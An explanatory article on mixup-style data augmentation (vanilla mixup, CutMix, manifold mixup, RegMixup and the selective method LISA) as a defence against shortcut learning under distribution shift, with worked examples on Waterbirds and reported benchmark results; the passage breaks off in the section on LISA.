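# Mixup as a defence against shortcuts under distribution shift, and its limits when several shortcuts coexist

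## What are shortcuts, and what does mixup do to the training data?

Mixup trains machine-learning models on blends of their training examples. In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each have an input (a photograph, say) and a label (the right answer). A training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Mixup instead gives the model weighted averages of two inputs, and averages their labels with the same weights. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup* to reduce memorisation of the training data and sensitivity to tiny input changes designed to cause errors. Later researchers used it to address a different weakness, in which models reach the right answer through a clue that fails once the data change.

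A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every environment under consideration. A spurious attribute predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on one. Most papers in this literature study shortcuts using the same dataset of bird pictures.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The label is whether the bird is a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl, such as a pelican, gull or mallard) or a landbird (any other species). The spurious attribute is the background, which shows either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the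 waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

A group consists of all examples that share the same label and spurious attribute values. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups; a second two-valued attribute, as in UrbanCars, would give eight. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the training counts below. The table also gives each group a two-number code, the first number for the bird and the second for the background, with 1 for water and 0 for land. The correct label is always the first number. This simplified version of Waterbirds can be worked through by hand.

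| Group | Code (bird, background) | Training images | Share | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (0, 0) | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbird on water | (0, 1) | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | (1, 0) | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

A model that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95.0%. It would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. A second model that recognises the bird itself in 90% of images, whatever the background, would have an average accuracy five points lower, even though it is the only one of the two that recognises birds.

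The ranking reverses under worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The first model scores 0% and the second 90%.

The test set makes the failure easier to measure. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 5,794 test images and 1,199 validation images (the data on which researchers choose settings). In both sets, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on water and half on land, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a stable estimate. The background rule would therefore classify exactly half of the test images correctly. But Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the *training* set, and the same rule would score 95% on that average. A model can therefore have a high reported average on Waterbirds and still fail completely on two of the four groups,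 even though the test set is balanced.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and some of its labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses a version with corrected labels. Even a few wrong labels could matter in a group of 56 images.

### Why standard training permits shortcuts

The standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

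(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) lies from the label yᵢ. Every training image counts equally in this average. In Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land contribute 1.2% of the terms, so a model can do badly on all of them at little cost to the quantity that ERM minimises.

ERM could instead learn the shape of the bird, which also predicts the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why it often does not. The training data contain images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Water may be easier to learn than the differences between dozens of species. The core feature may also be noisier than the spurious one, in which case the shortcut is the better predictor on the training set. Finally, a large network can memorise the few images that contradict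 the shortcut, and so fit the training data without learning the core feature well.

According to the same survey, an attribute is spurious only relative to a task. Someone sorting the pictures by habitat would need the background, and plumage would be the spurious attribute. Even a perfect correlation in the training data can be spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collect data. For example, if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, the signature would also be a spurious attribute.

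### Two kinds of distribution shift

A shortcut causes errors when the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. Yao and colleagues describe both distributions as mixtures of domains, where a domain is a source or setting such as a background, a hospital or a year. They distinguish two cases of distribution shift.

Under subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and test data, but in different proportions. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, only 5% of waterbirds are shown on land in training, compared with 50% at test time. Under domain shift, the test data come from sources that are absent from training, as when a team trains a model on scans from a few hospitals and then uses it in a new one.

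The difference matters for any remedy because under subpopulation shift the training set already contains some counterexamples to the shortcut, and a method can try to make more of them. Under domain shift, the training set contains no examples from the new source, so the method depends on the new domains sharing some properties with the old ones, an assumption Yao and colleagues state openly.

### The mixup operation

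Mixup changes the data and leaves the model alone. Take two training examples, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The new example is

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

For an image, x is the full grid of pixel values. The label y is one-hot, meaning it is a list with one entry per class, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ordinary mixup, which many papers call vanilla mixup, draws the two examples at random from the training set. Selective mixup uses only pairs that meet a rule, such as having the same class but different backgrounds.

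Suppose the first image shows a waterbird on water, the second a landbird on land, and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first image and 50 in the second gets the value 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. Done for every pixel, this yields a double exposure, with the waterbird and its lake showing strongly and the landbird and its forest faintly. The first label is waterbird 1, landbird 0, and the second is waterbird 0, landbird 1, so the mixed label is waterbird 0.7, landbird 0.3. In the two-number code, the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) give

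0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 0) = (0.7, 0.7),

with 0.7 as the label.

A fractional label changes which prediction is best. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to "waterbird". Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on the mixed example is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99. Training thus pushes the model's output to change linearly from one label to the other as the input moves from one image to the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that this linear behaviour reduces erratic swings in the predictions away from the training examples, and is a sensible default because it is among the simplest behaviours possible.

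The coefficient λ is random. It follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with both parameters set to the same number α > 0. Its density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) (1 − λ)^(α−1),

which is symmetric around one half and so favours neither image. The choice of α decides how thorough the blending is. At α = 1 every value of λ is equally likely. Below 1 the draws pile up near 0 and 1, so that most blends look almost like a single training image; above 1 they gather around one half. One image carries more than 90% of the weight in about 67% of draws at α = 0.2, in 20% at α = 1 and in about 6% at α = 2. As α approaches 0 the blends disappear and mixup turns back into ERM.

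Researchers use quite different values of α. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 for CIFAR, two datasets of small images, but recommend 0.1 to 0.4 for ImageNet, a far larger collection, where they found that a large α leads to underfitting (the model no longer fits even its training data well). Yao and colleagues use α = 2, which produces heavily blended images. Models trained with mixup in different papers may therefore have had rather different training data.

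Mixup takes a few lines of code to implement. The program loads a small batch of examples, makes a shuffled copy, draws one λ and averages the batch with its copy. Users don't need to know which attribute is spurious, or that there is one. At test time the model receives unmixed inputs.

### CutMix and manifold mixup

Averaging the pixels of two images produces a picture that no camera would take. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) considered such pictures locally ambiguous and proposed *CutMix*, which instead replaces a rectangle of the first image with the same region of the second. The rectangle's width and height are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the area, and the labels are mixed in proportion to area. With λ = 0.75 and an image 224 pixels square, the patch is 112 pixels square and covers a quarter of the image. A waterbird image with such a patch from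 a landbird image gets the label waterbird 0.75, landbird 0.25.

The label depends on the area of the patch, not its contents. On data like Waterbirds, a patch covering a quarter of the image could contain only forest, and the label would still move a quarter of the way towards "landbird". Training on such a pair rewards the model for predicting the label from the background.

Neither operation suits text, because a word-by-word average of two sentences is meaningless. Manifold mixup avoids this problem by mixing inside the network. Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called a hidden representation. In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) pick a layer at random from an eligible set and run two batches through the network up to that layer. They then average both the hidden representations and the labels of the two batches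 with weight λ, and run the mixed representations through the remaining layers. Training on the resulting loss updates every parameter in the network, including those in layers before the mixing. If the raw input is the only eligible layer, the procedure is ordinary mixup.

For text, a researcher can mix the representations that a pre-trained language model such as BERT produces, as Yao and colleagues do on their two text datasets. They use pixel-averaging mixup for Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, and CutMix for their other image data.

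### The other datasets

Colored MNIST divides handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with colour as the spurious attribute. In the version Yao and colleagues use, 80% of the training images in one class are red and 80% in the other are green, and the test set has different colour proportions. They also flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that identifies every digit correctly would match the recorded label only 75% of the time, while colour matches it in 80% of training images. By design, the shortcut therefore predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, and 75% is about the best worst-group accuracy to expect from a model that ignores colour.

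CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. The training set holds 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. The skew is lopsided, unlike the one in Waterbirds, since about 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model can therefore gain by treating "male" as strong evidence against blond hair, whereas "female" alone leaves hair colour uncertain. Both datasets are still standard benchmarks, and *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tests on them.

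CivilComments contains about 450,000 online comments, and the task is to classify each as toxic or not. The spurious attributes are eight demographic identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. A model uses a shortcut if it treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

CivilComments belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real use. Four other WILDS datasets serve as tests of domain shift. The last column of the table gives the values Yao and colleagues computed for Cramér's V, which measures the association between domain and label from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

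| Dataset | Input and label | What changes between training and test | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Lymph-node scan; tumour or no tumour | Hospital: three for training, a fifth for testing | 0.0004 |
| FMoW | Satellite image; 62 kinds of building or land use | Year: before 2013 for training, after 2015 for testing | 0.11 |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells; 1,139 genetic treatments | Experimental batch: 33 for training, 14 others for testing | 0.007 |
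| Amazon | Product review; one to five stars | Reviewer | 0.34 |

The same measure is 0.87 for Waterbirds and CivilComments, 0.60 for Colored MNIST and 0.31 for CelebA. It is close to zero for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, so identifying the hospital or the batch would barely help a model predict the label. Those two datasets are probably difficult because the test images look unlike the training images, and there is little link between attribute and label for a method to break.

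## When does ordinary mixup help under distribution shift, and why does it leave shortcuts in place?

Ordinary mixup mainly reduces overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training examples that new data do not share. A shortcut would still hold in new data collected the same way. In Waterbirds, for example, the link between water and waterbirds holds across 95% of the training set and would hold equally well in a fresh sample. A method can therefore reduce overfitting a good deal without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut. Most of the theory and experiments on ordinary mixup are consistent with this explanation, though the results on one text dataset look better than it would predict.

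### Mixup as a penalty on steep predictions

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, rewrote the mixup loss as the standard loss plus some extra terms. They start from a property of cross-entropy. Let f(x) be the model's raw score for "waterbird", which it turns into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The loss is then

ln(1 + e^(f(x))) − y f(x),

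and the label y enters it linearly. The loss on a blend with label λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂ is therefore λ times the loss with label y₁ plus (1 − λ) times the loss with label y₂. On average, this is the same as keeping one of the two labels whole and picking the first with probability λ. Mixup thus amounts to training on an original example (xᵢ, yᵢ) whose input has moved part of the way towards another training input xⱼ, while its label has stayed put:

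xᵢ + (1 − λ)(xⱼ − xᵢ).

In this version, λ follows a Beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and α, so the mixed input is usually closer to the image that supplied the label.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near xᵢ using the derivatives of the model at xᵢ. To second order, the mixup loss is the standard loss plus R₁ + R₂ + R₃. Write ∇f for the gradient of the score with respect to the input and x̄ for the average training input. The first two terms are

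R₁ = m₁ × average over i of (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)·(x̄ − xᵢ)

R₂ = ½ m₂ × average over i and j of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [∇f(xᵢ)·(xⱼ − xᵢ)]².

R₃ contains the second derivatives of f. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so these derivatives are zero almost everywhere and R₃ drops out. The factors m₁ and m₂ are the averages of 1 − λ and (1 − λ)², which equal α/(2α + 1) and half of that. They rise from 0.14 and 0.07 at α = 0.2 to 0.40 and 0.20 at α = 2, so heavier blending increases the penalties.

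The product ∇f(xᵢ)·(xⱼ − xᵢ) estimates how much the score would change from one training image to another, and R₂ penalises the square of that change. The penalty is largest where the model is unsure, because p(1 − p) peaks at p = ½. R₁ also penalises steepness on images the model classifies well, in proportion to the remaining error, but its sign can reverse on images the model gets wrong.

The expansion is approximate but seems accurate in small experiments. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network on a toy dataset, once with the exact mixup loss and once with the approximate one, and the loss curves nearly coincided. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, found similar agreement for a small image network on CIFAR-10 using their own version of the expansion, although they left out the second-derivative term because it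 made training unstable.

For models such as logistic regression, Zhang, Deng and colleagues reduce the extra terms to one penalty proportional to θᵀΣθ, where θ holds the model's weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. θᵀΣθ is therefore the variance of the model's scores across the training set. They prove that limiting this penalty also limits the gap between training and test loss. Their bound depends on the number of directions in which the inputs vary, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. They also use the expansion to connect mixup with robustness to small adversarial changes.

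The test loss in the bound is the loss on new data from the *training* distribution, where the background still predicts the label. The penalty also does not depend on which features make the scores vary. A model that scores images by the bird's shape and one that scores them by the background receive the same penalty if their scores vary equally and their predictions are equally uncertain.

### Softer labels

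Carratino and colleagues describe mixup as standard training on altered data. The larger of the two mixing weights, θ, lies between ½ and 1 and has average θ̄. Mixup pulls each example's input and label towards their averages over the training set, keeping only a fraction θ̄ of the original distance, and adds random noise with mean zero to both. The input noise and label noise are correlated because both come from the same second example.

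With α = 2, the setting that Yao and colleagues use, θ̄ is about 0.69. About 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, so the average label is 0.23. Mixup pulls labels toward this average, lowering a waterbird's label from 1 to about 0.76 and raising a landbird's from 0 to about 0.07. Models trained on these softer labels make less confident predictions. For linear models with cross-entropy, Carratino and colleagues prove that this softening raises the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty.

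Their description also implies that a mixup-trained model, having learned from shrunken inputs, should receive shrunken inputs at test time and have its outputs stretched back afterwards. This correction improved accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR test sets, but the improvement did not carry over to shifted data, even for the same trained model. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions such as noise, the correction lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 46.4% at α = 0.25. On corrupted CIFAR images, its disadvantage grew with the strength of the corruption.

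### Rare features and the timing of the benefit

The original argument for mixup was that it makes a network behave linearly between training examples. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* by training networks on CIFAR-10 with different mixing weights for images and labels, instead of the shared weight that standard mixup uses. In one version the two weights were independent random draws between 0.5 and 1; in another they were fixed at 0.7 for the images and 0.8 for the labels. These versions did about as well as standard mixup, and sometimes better, so matching the weights can't be essential to the gain.

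Their alternative explanation concerns features that appear in few training examples. In their theoretical model, each image consists of patches, one of which carries a feature of the correct class. This feature is usually a common one, but with a small probability ρ it is rare. If most cows in a dataset are brown, for instance, black cows carry the rare feature. The other patches hold mostly random noise. ρ is proportional to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of training examples. Constants aside, 10,000 examples would include about ten with a rare feature.

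Zou and colleagues prove that a two-layer network under standard training learns the common features but not the rare ones. The rare features contribute too little to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, so the network fits the few rare examples by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new images. Mixup blends rare features with common ones. This couples their gradients, so the network's fast learning of the common features helps it learn the rare ones faster too, and the test error falls almost to zero.

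The theorem applies more naturally to unusual-looking waterbirds than to waterbirds in misleading surroundings, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. In the theoretical model, features of the wrong class appear only as a faint background signal, with a strength of order 1/n. But the forest behind a waterbird on land appears at full strength and is the strongest sign of a landbird.

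The same analysis implies that most of the benefit arrives early in training. Zou and colleagues therefore switched mixup off partway through and continued with unmixed images. The test error was as low as with mixup throughout, or lower. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that test error can fall and then rise again as training with mixup continues, and attributes the rise to label noise that depends on the data. A blend's label comes from a formula and may not be the best label for what the picture shows. If 10% of a blend comes from a landbird that has become invisible, the label is still one tenth "landbird". According to the paper, the network fits the clean patterns first and the noise later. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes the same decline in performance on many common datasets after very long training.

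Training length therefore matters in any comparison of mixup with ERM. It may matter even more for worst-group accuracy, because the stopping point that works best for average accuracy may not work best for a group of 56 images.

### A two-valued example

We can use a small example to check what mixing random pairs does to a shortcut. Suppose the label y and a spurious attribute a each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and a equals y in 95% of the examples.

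| Label y | Attribute a | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 47.5% |
| −1 | −1 | 47.5% |
| +1 | −1 | 2.5% |
| −1 | +1 | 2.5% |

Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The product ya is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so their covariance is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Because both variances are 1, the correlation and the slope of the least-squares line that predicts y from a are also 0.9.

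Now draw two examples independently and mix them, giving ã = λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂ and ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂. For a fixed λ,

Cov(ã, ỹ) = λ² Cov(a₁, y₁) + (1 − λ)² Cov(a₂, y₂) + λ(1 − λ)[Cov(a₁, y₂) + Cov(a₂, y₁)].

The square bracket is zero, because the attribute of one example has no connection with the label of another example drawn independently. The covariance is therefore 0.9 × [λ² + (1 − λ)²]. The same calculation gives λ² + (1 − λ)² for the variance of ã and for the variance of ỹ. Averaging over λ replaces this factor by

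s = (α + 1)/(2α + 1),

which is 0.86 at α = 0.2, 0.67 at α = 1 and 0.60 at α = 2. At α = 1, for example, the covariance falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and both variances fall from 1 to 0.667. The correlation is 0.6/0.667 = 0.9, and the slope is 0.9 as well. Mixing has squeezed the data towards the centre and left the relationship between attribute and label as it was.

Counting counterexamples also helps explain the result. Before mixing, 5% of the examples contradict the shortcut. After mixing, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the blends contain at least one of these counterexamples. Mixup spreads them over nearly twice as many training inputs but also dilutes each one, and the two effects cancel exactly, leaving the correlation unchanged.

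Suppose we add a core feature c, also +1 or −1, that matches the label in 90% of examples and whose errors are unrelated to those of a. The least-squares prediction of y from both is about 0.32c + 0.67a, so its sign always matches a. The model is therefore right in 95% of examples overall, but in none of those where the attribute a contradicts the label. Mixup multiplies every variance and covariance in this problem by s, so both weights stay the same and worst-group accuracy remains 0%. If c had matched the label perfectly, least squares would have put all the weight on c, with or without mixup.

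Yao and colleagues prove that, for any number of features and with unlimited data, ordinary mixup gives the same least-squares slope and intercept as ERM, and so the same worst-group error. Carratino and colleagues show that for a linear model with squared error, averaging the mixup loss over all pairs in a finite training set also gives the ordinary least-squares solution. The expansion into penalties leads to the same conclusion. For squared error and centred data, R₁ and R₂ add up to −α/(2α + 1) times the standard loss, so mixup only rescales the objective.

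### What the linear result leaves open

The result depends on squared error and a linear model. Under cross-entropy, the extra terms need not cancel, even for a linear classifier. Correlation also measures only the linear part of a relationship. Blending creates new attribute values (at λ = ½ the attribute can be 0), and a deep network can respond to them nonlinearly.

A more important difference is that the model in the example receives c and a as ready-made numbers, while an image network has to learn its own detectors for birds and backgrounds. Zou and colleagues show that mixup can change which features a network learns. Blending also makes it harder to memorise the few waterbirds on land, because the same image rarely appears twice in the same form. We can't determine from the linear calculation whether the network would then learn the bird properly or just fit those images less well.

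### Results on data with one shortcut

Yao and colleagues compared LISA, their selective method, with ordinary mixup, and LISA did better on all four datasets below. The figures are averages over three training runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Dataset | Kind of mixing | Average accuracy, ERM → mixup | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pixel averaging | 97.0% → 81.0% | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 56.2 ± 0.2% |
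| CelebA | CutMix | 94.9% → 95.8% | 47.8 ± 3.7% | 46.4 ± 0.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Pixel averaging | 27.8% → 32.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 3.1 ± 2.4% |
| CivilComments | Manifold mixup | 92.2% → 90.8% | 56.0 ± 3.6% | 67.2 ± 1.2% |

On CelebA, the change in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the spread between ERM runs. On Colored MNIST, mixup did slightly better than ERM, but random guessing would get about 50% in every group, so a model at 3.1% is still following the colour almost completely. Both results are close to what the linear calculation predicts.

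On Waterbirds, mixup lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points and average accuracy by 16. The drop in average accuracy is too large to come from the worst group alone, so the model seems to have become worse at the task in general. Heavy blending at α = 2 may have caused underfitting, which the original mixup paper observed on ImageNet. The model may also have over-trained, since it made up to 300 passes through a small dataset. Yao and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

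CivilComments is the exception, with a gain of 11.2 points. It was the only one of the four datasets with text, manifold mixup and as few as three passes through the data, so it is hard to tell which of these made the difference. Yao and colleagues also tried mixing only examples that share both label and identity group. Such pairs contain no information for separating identity from toxicity, yet worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. The gain may therefore come from better regularisation of the language model, unless drawing pairs within groups also changed how often each group appeared in training.

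Mixup gives more consistent results when something else has already removed the correlation. When Yao and colleagues balanced the groups by taking equal numbers from each, mixup scored higher than ERM on all three image datasets: 74.3% against 73.7% on Colored MNIST, 88.2% against 88.1% on Waterbirds, and 88.9% against 86.1% on CelebA. Only the CelebA difference is large enough to matter much.

They also combined mixup with upweighting, which makes small groups count for more in training. Here the picture is less tidy:

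| Dataset | Worst group, upweighting alone | Worst group, upweighting and mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 66.0% | 71.8% |
| CelebA | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| CivilComments | 69.2% | 66.1% |

Upweighting raised worst-group accuracy over ERM on every dataset, by 35 points on CelebA, for example. Adding mixup then changed it by two to six points in either direction, so in this setting most of the protection against the shortcut came from upweighting.

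Accuracy alone does not show whether a model still uses the attribute, so Yao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess the domain (the colour or the background) from the model's raw scores. On Colored MNIST, the classifier was right 82.9% of the time for the ERM model and 92.3% for the mixup model; on Waterbirds, it was right 95.0% and 94.5% of the time. However, scores that reflected only the true label would also help to predict a domain that correlates with the label. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the scores of examples with the same label across domains. With mixup, the divergence between domains rose from 1.9 to 2.9 on Waterbirds, meaning the scores depended more on the background, and fell from 6.3 to 4.7 on Colored MNIST, meaning they depended less on colour. Neither measure shows that mixup removed the attribute.

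### Results on new hospitals, years and batches

Under domain shift there may be no strong shortcut to remove, so a good regulariser might do better. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary mixup with ERM on the four WILDS datasets described earlier and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs whose surroundings change between training and test.

| Dataset | Accuracy reported | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
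| Camelyon17 | Average, new hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4% | 71.2 ± 5.3% |
| FMoW | Worst domain | 32.8 ± 0.5% | 34.2 ± 0.5% |
| RxRx1 | Average, new batches | 29.9 ± 0.4% | 26.5 ± 0.5% |
| Amazon | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8% | 53.3 ± 0.0% |
| MetaShift | Worst group | 52.1 ± 0.4% | 51.3 ± 0.7% |

Mixup helped on the satellite images of FMoW and hurt on the cell images of RxRx1. The FMoW gain is modest, and its exact size is uncertain because the paper's main results give ERM 32.3% with a spread of 1.25 points. The difference on Camelyon17 is within the variation between runs, even with ten runs per method. Mixup did slightly worse than ERM on Amazon and MetaShift.

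The many classes of RxRx1 differ in subtle details of how cells look. CutMix may destroy some of those details when it pastes part of one image into another, and two randomly drawn images almost always come from different classes. This could plausibly explain the loss of 3.4 points, but this comparison does not test it.

### RegMixup

Mixup has worked better under covariate shift, where the appearance of the inputs changes but the relationship between input and label stays the same. Typical examples are blurred photographs, or drawings of objects that the model learned to recognise from photographs. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) confirmed this advantage, found a weakness that comes with it, and proposed a small change to the loss.

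The weakness concerns unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a house number given to a model trained only on animals and vehicles. A common way to detect these is to measure the entropy of the prediction, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ over the classes k, and reject the input if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain, 0.61 for a 70–30 split between two classes and 0.69 for an even split. This method works only if predictions on familiar inputs have lower entropy than predictions on unfamiliar ones.

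Mixup raises the entropy of both. The program draws one λ per batch or pair, and λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network hardly ever trains on a clean image with a definite label and learns to spread its probability across classes on every input. Pinto and colleagues checked this by blending pairs of CIFAR-10 images in 20 steps and recording the entropy at each step. The standard network had low entropy along the whole path, so it was overconfident on the blends. The mixup network had raised entropy almost everywhere, including near the ends, where the inputs are almost ordinary images.

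RegMixup puts the clean images back. For each example it minimises

CE(p(xᵢ), yᵢ) + η CE(p(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ),

where CE is cross-entropy, x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the blended image and label, and η sets the weight of the mixup term. Pinto and colleagues found that η made little difference and set it to 1. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as standard training, against 1.2 times for mixup.

The clean term also changes which values of λ work best. With mixup alone, tuning usually gives an α of around 0.2, which keeps most blends close to a real image. Stronger blends would make the training images too unlike the test images. In RegMixup the clean term already supplies realistic images, and tuning led to α = 10 or 20. About 63% of λ draws fall between 0.4 and 0.6 at α = 10, and about 80% at α = 20. The network learns to make confident predictions on clean images and uncertain ones on heavy mixtures, which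 stand in for unfamiliar inputs. In the blending test, the entropy of its predictions was low at both ends of the path and high in between.

The table gives results for a wide residual network on the CIFAR datasets and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last two rows report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

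| Test | Standard training | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test set | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected images | 84.8% | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 with artificial corruptions | 52.5% | 57.0% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 36.4% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-A, difficult natural photographs | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
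| CIFAR-10 model detecting house numbers | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 model detecting CIFAR-100 images | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Ordinary mixup gained about five points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lost more than eight in detecting house numbers. RegMixup kept the gain and recovered the loss. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered versions of each image, did better than RegMixup on corrupted CIFAR-10, reaching 90.0%, but worse on newly collected images and on the ImageNet variants. Pinto and colleagues tuned their settings on a tenth of the test set and then removed that tenth from it, so the tuning used images like those in the final test.

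These benchmarks change the quality or style of the pictures. They are not built around an attribute that predicts the class in training but not at test time, and they provide no worst-group accuracy. In the two-valued example, RegMixup's loss would leave reliance on the shortcut unchanged. The clean term has a covariance of 0.9 and a variance of 1, and the mixup term has both multiplied by s, so any weighted sum of the two terms gives a slope of 0.9.

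## How does choosing which examples to mix cancel a known shortcut?

Ordinary mixup preserves the link between attribute and label because it pairs training examples at random, and most random pairs repeat that link. If the domain of every example is recorded (its background or hospital, for example), a program can choose pairs that break the link. Yao and colleagues built LISA ("Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation") on this idea. An invariant predictor treats examples of a class alike in every domain.

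### The two pairing rules

The intra-label rule mixes two examples of the same class from different domains, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The blend shows both backgrounds, but its label is still "waterbird" because averaging two identical labels gives the same label.

Under the intra-domain rule, both examples come from the same domain but have different classes, such as a waterbird and a landbird that are both on water. At λ = 0.7, the label is 0.7 waterbird and 0.3 landbird, but the background is water in both images. The model can't predict these proportions from the background, so it has to use the birds.

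One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a mixing coefficient λ from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2.
2. With probability p_sel, use the intra-label rule for the whole batch. Otherwise use the intra-domain rule.
3. For each example, draw a random partner that satisfies the rule.
4. Average the examples and labels with weight λ, and update the model on the result.

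LISA needs domain labels during training but not at test time. It also needs examples that share a label, which Yao and colleagues list as a limitation for tasks such as object detection.

"Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation" uses cross-validation to choose p_sel, the probability of applying intra-label rather than intra-domain mixing. According to the paper, intra-label mixing tends to help more when there are many domains or the spurious correlation is fairly weak, and intra-domain mixing when the domain strongly predicts the label. The paper sets p_sel to 0.5 on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, which have two domains each. On CivilComments, it treats the eight identities as eight domains and sets p_sel to 1, so only intra-label mixing is used. Each rule helped when used alone on the three image datasets, and intra-domain mixing did slightly better.

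### Cancelling the correlation in the two-valued example

In the earlier example, the label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1, and they agree in 95% of cases, which gives a covariance of 0.9. An intra-label pair has one label y and two opposite attributes, a and −a. Mixing gives

ã = λa + (1 − λ)(−a) = (2λ − 1)a

ỹ = y.

The program draws λ independently of the examples, so

Cov(ã, ỹ) = E[2λ − 1] × E[ay] = 0 × 0.9 = 0.

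The first factor is zero because λ is symmetric about one half. The examples in an intra-domain pair share an attribute a and have opposite labels, y and −y. Mixing them gives ã = a and ỹ = (2λ − 1)y, so the covariance is again 0 × 0.9 = 0. Combining the two rules also gives zero covariance for any value of p_sel.

The cancellation depends on λ being distributed symmetrically about 0.5. If λ were always 0.7, an intra-label blend would keep 0.4 of the first example's attribute, and the covariance would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. But λ = 0.3 is just as likely and contributes −0.36. Because 2λ − 1 is symmetric about zero, the mixed attribute also has the same distribution for both labels, so the attribute alone carries no information about the label, even for a nonlinear rule.

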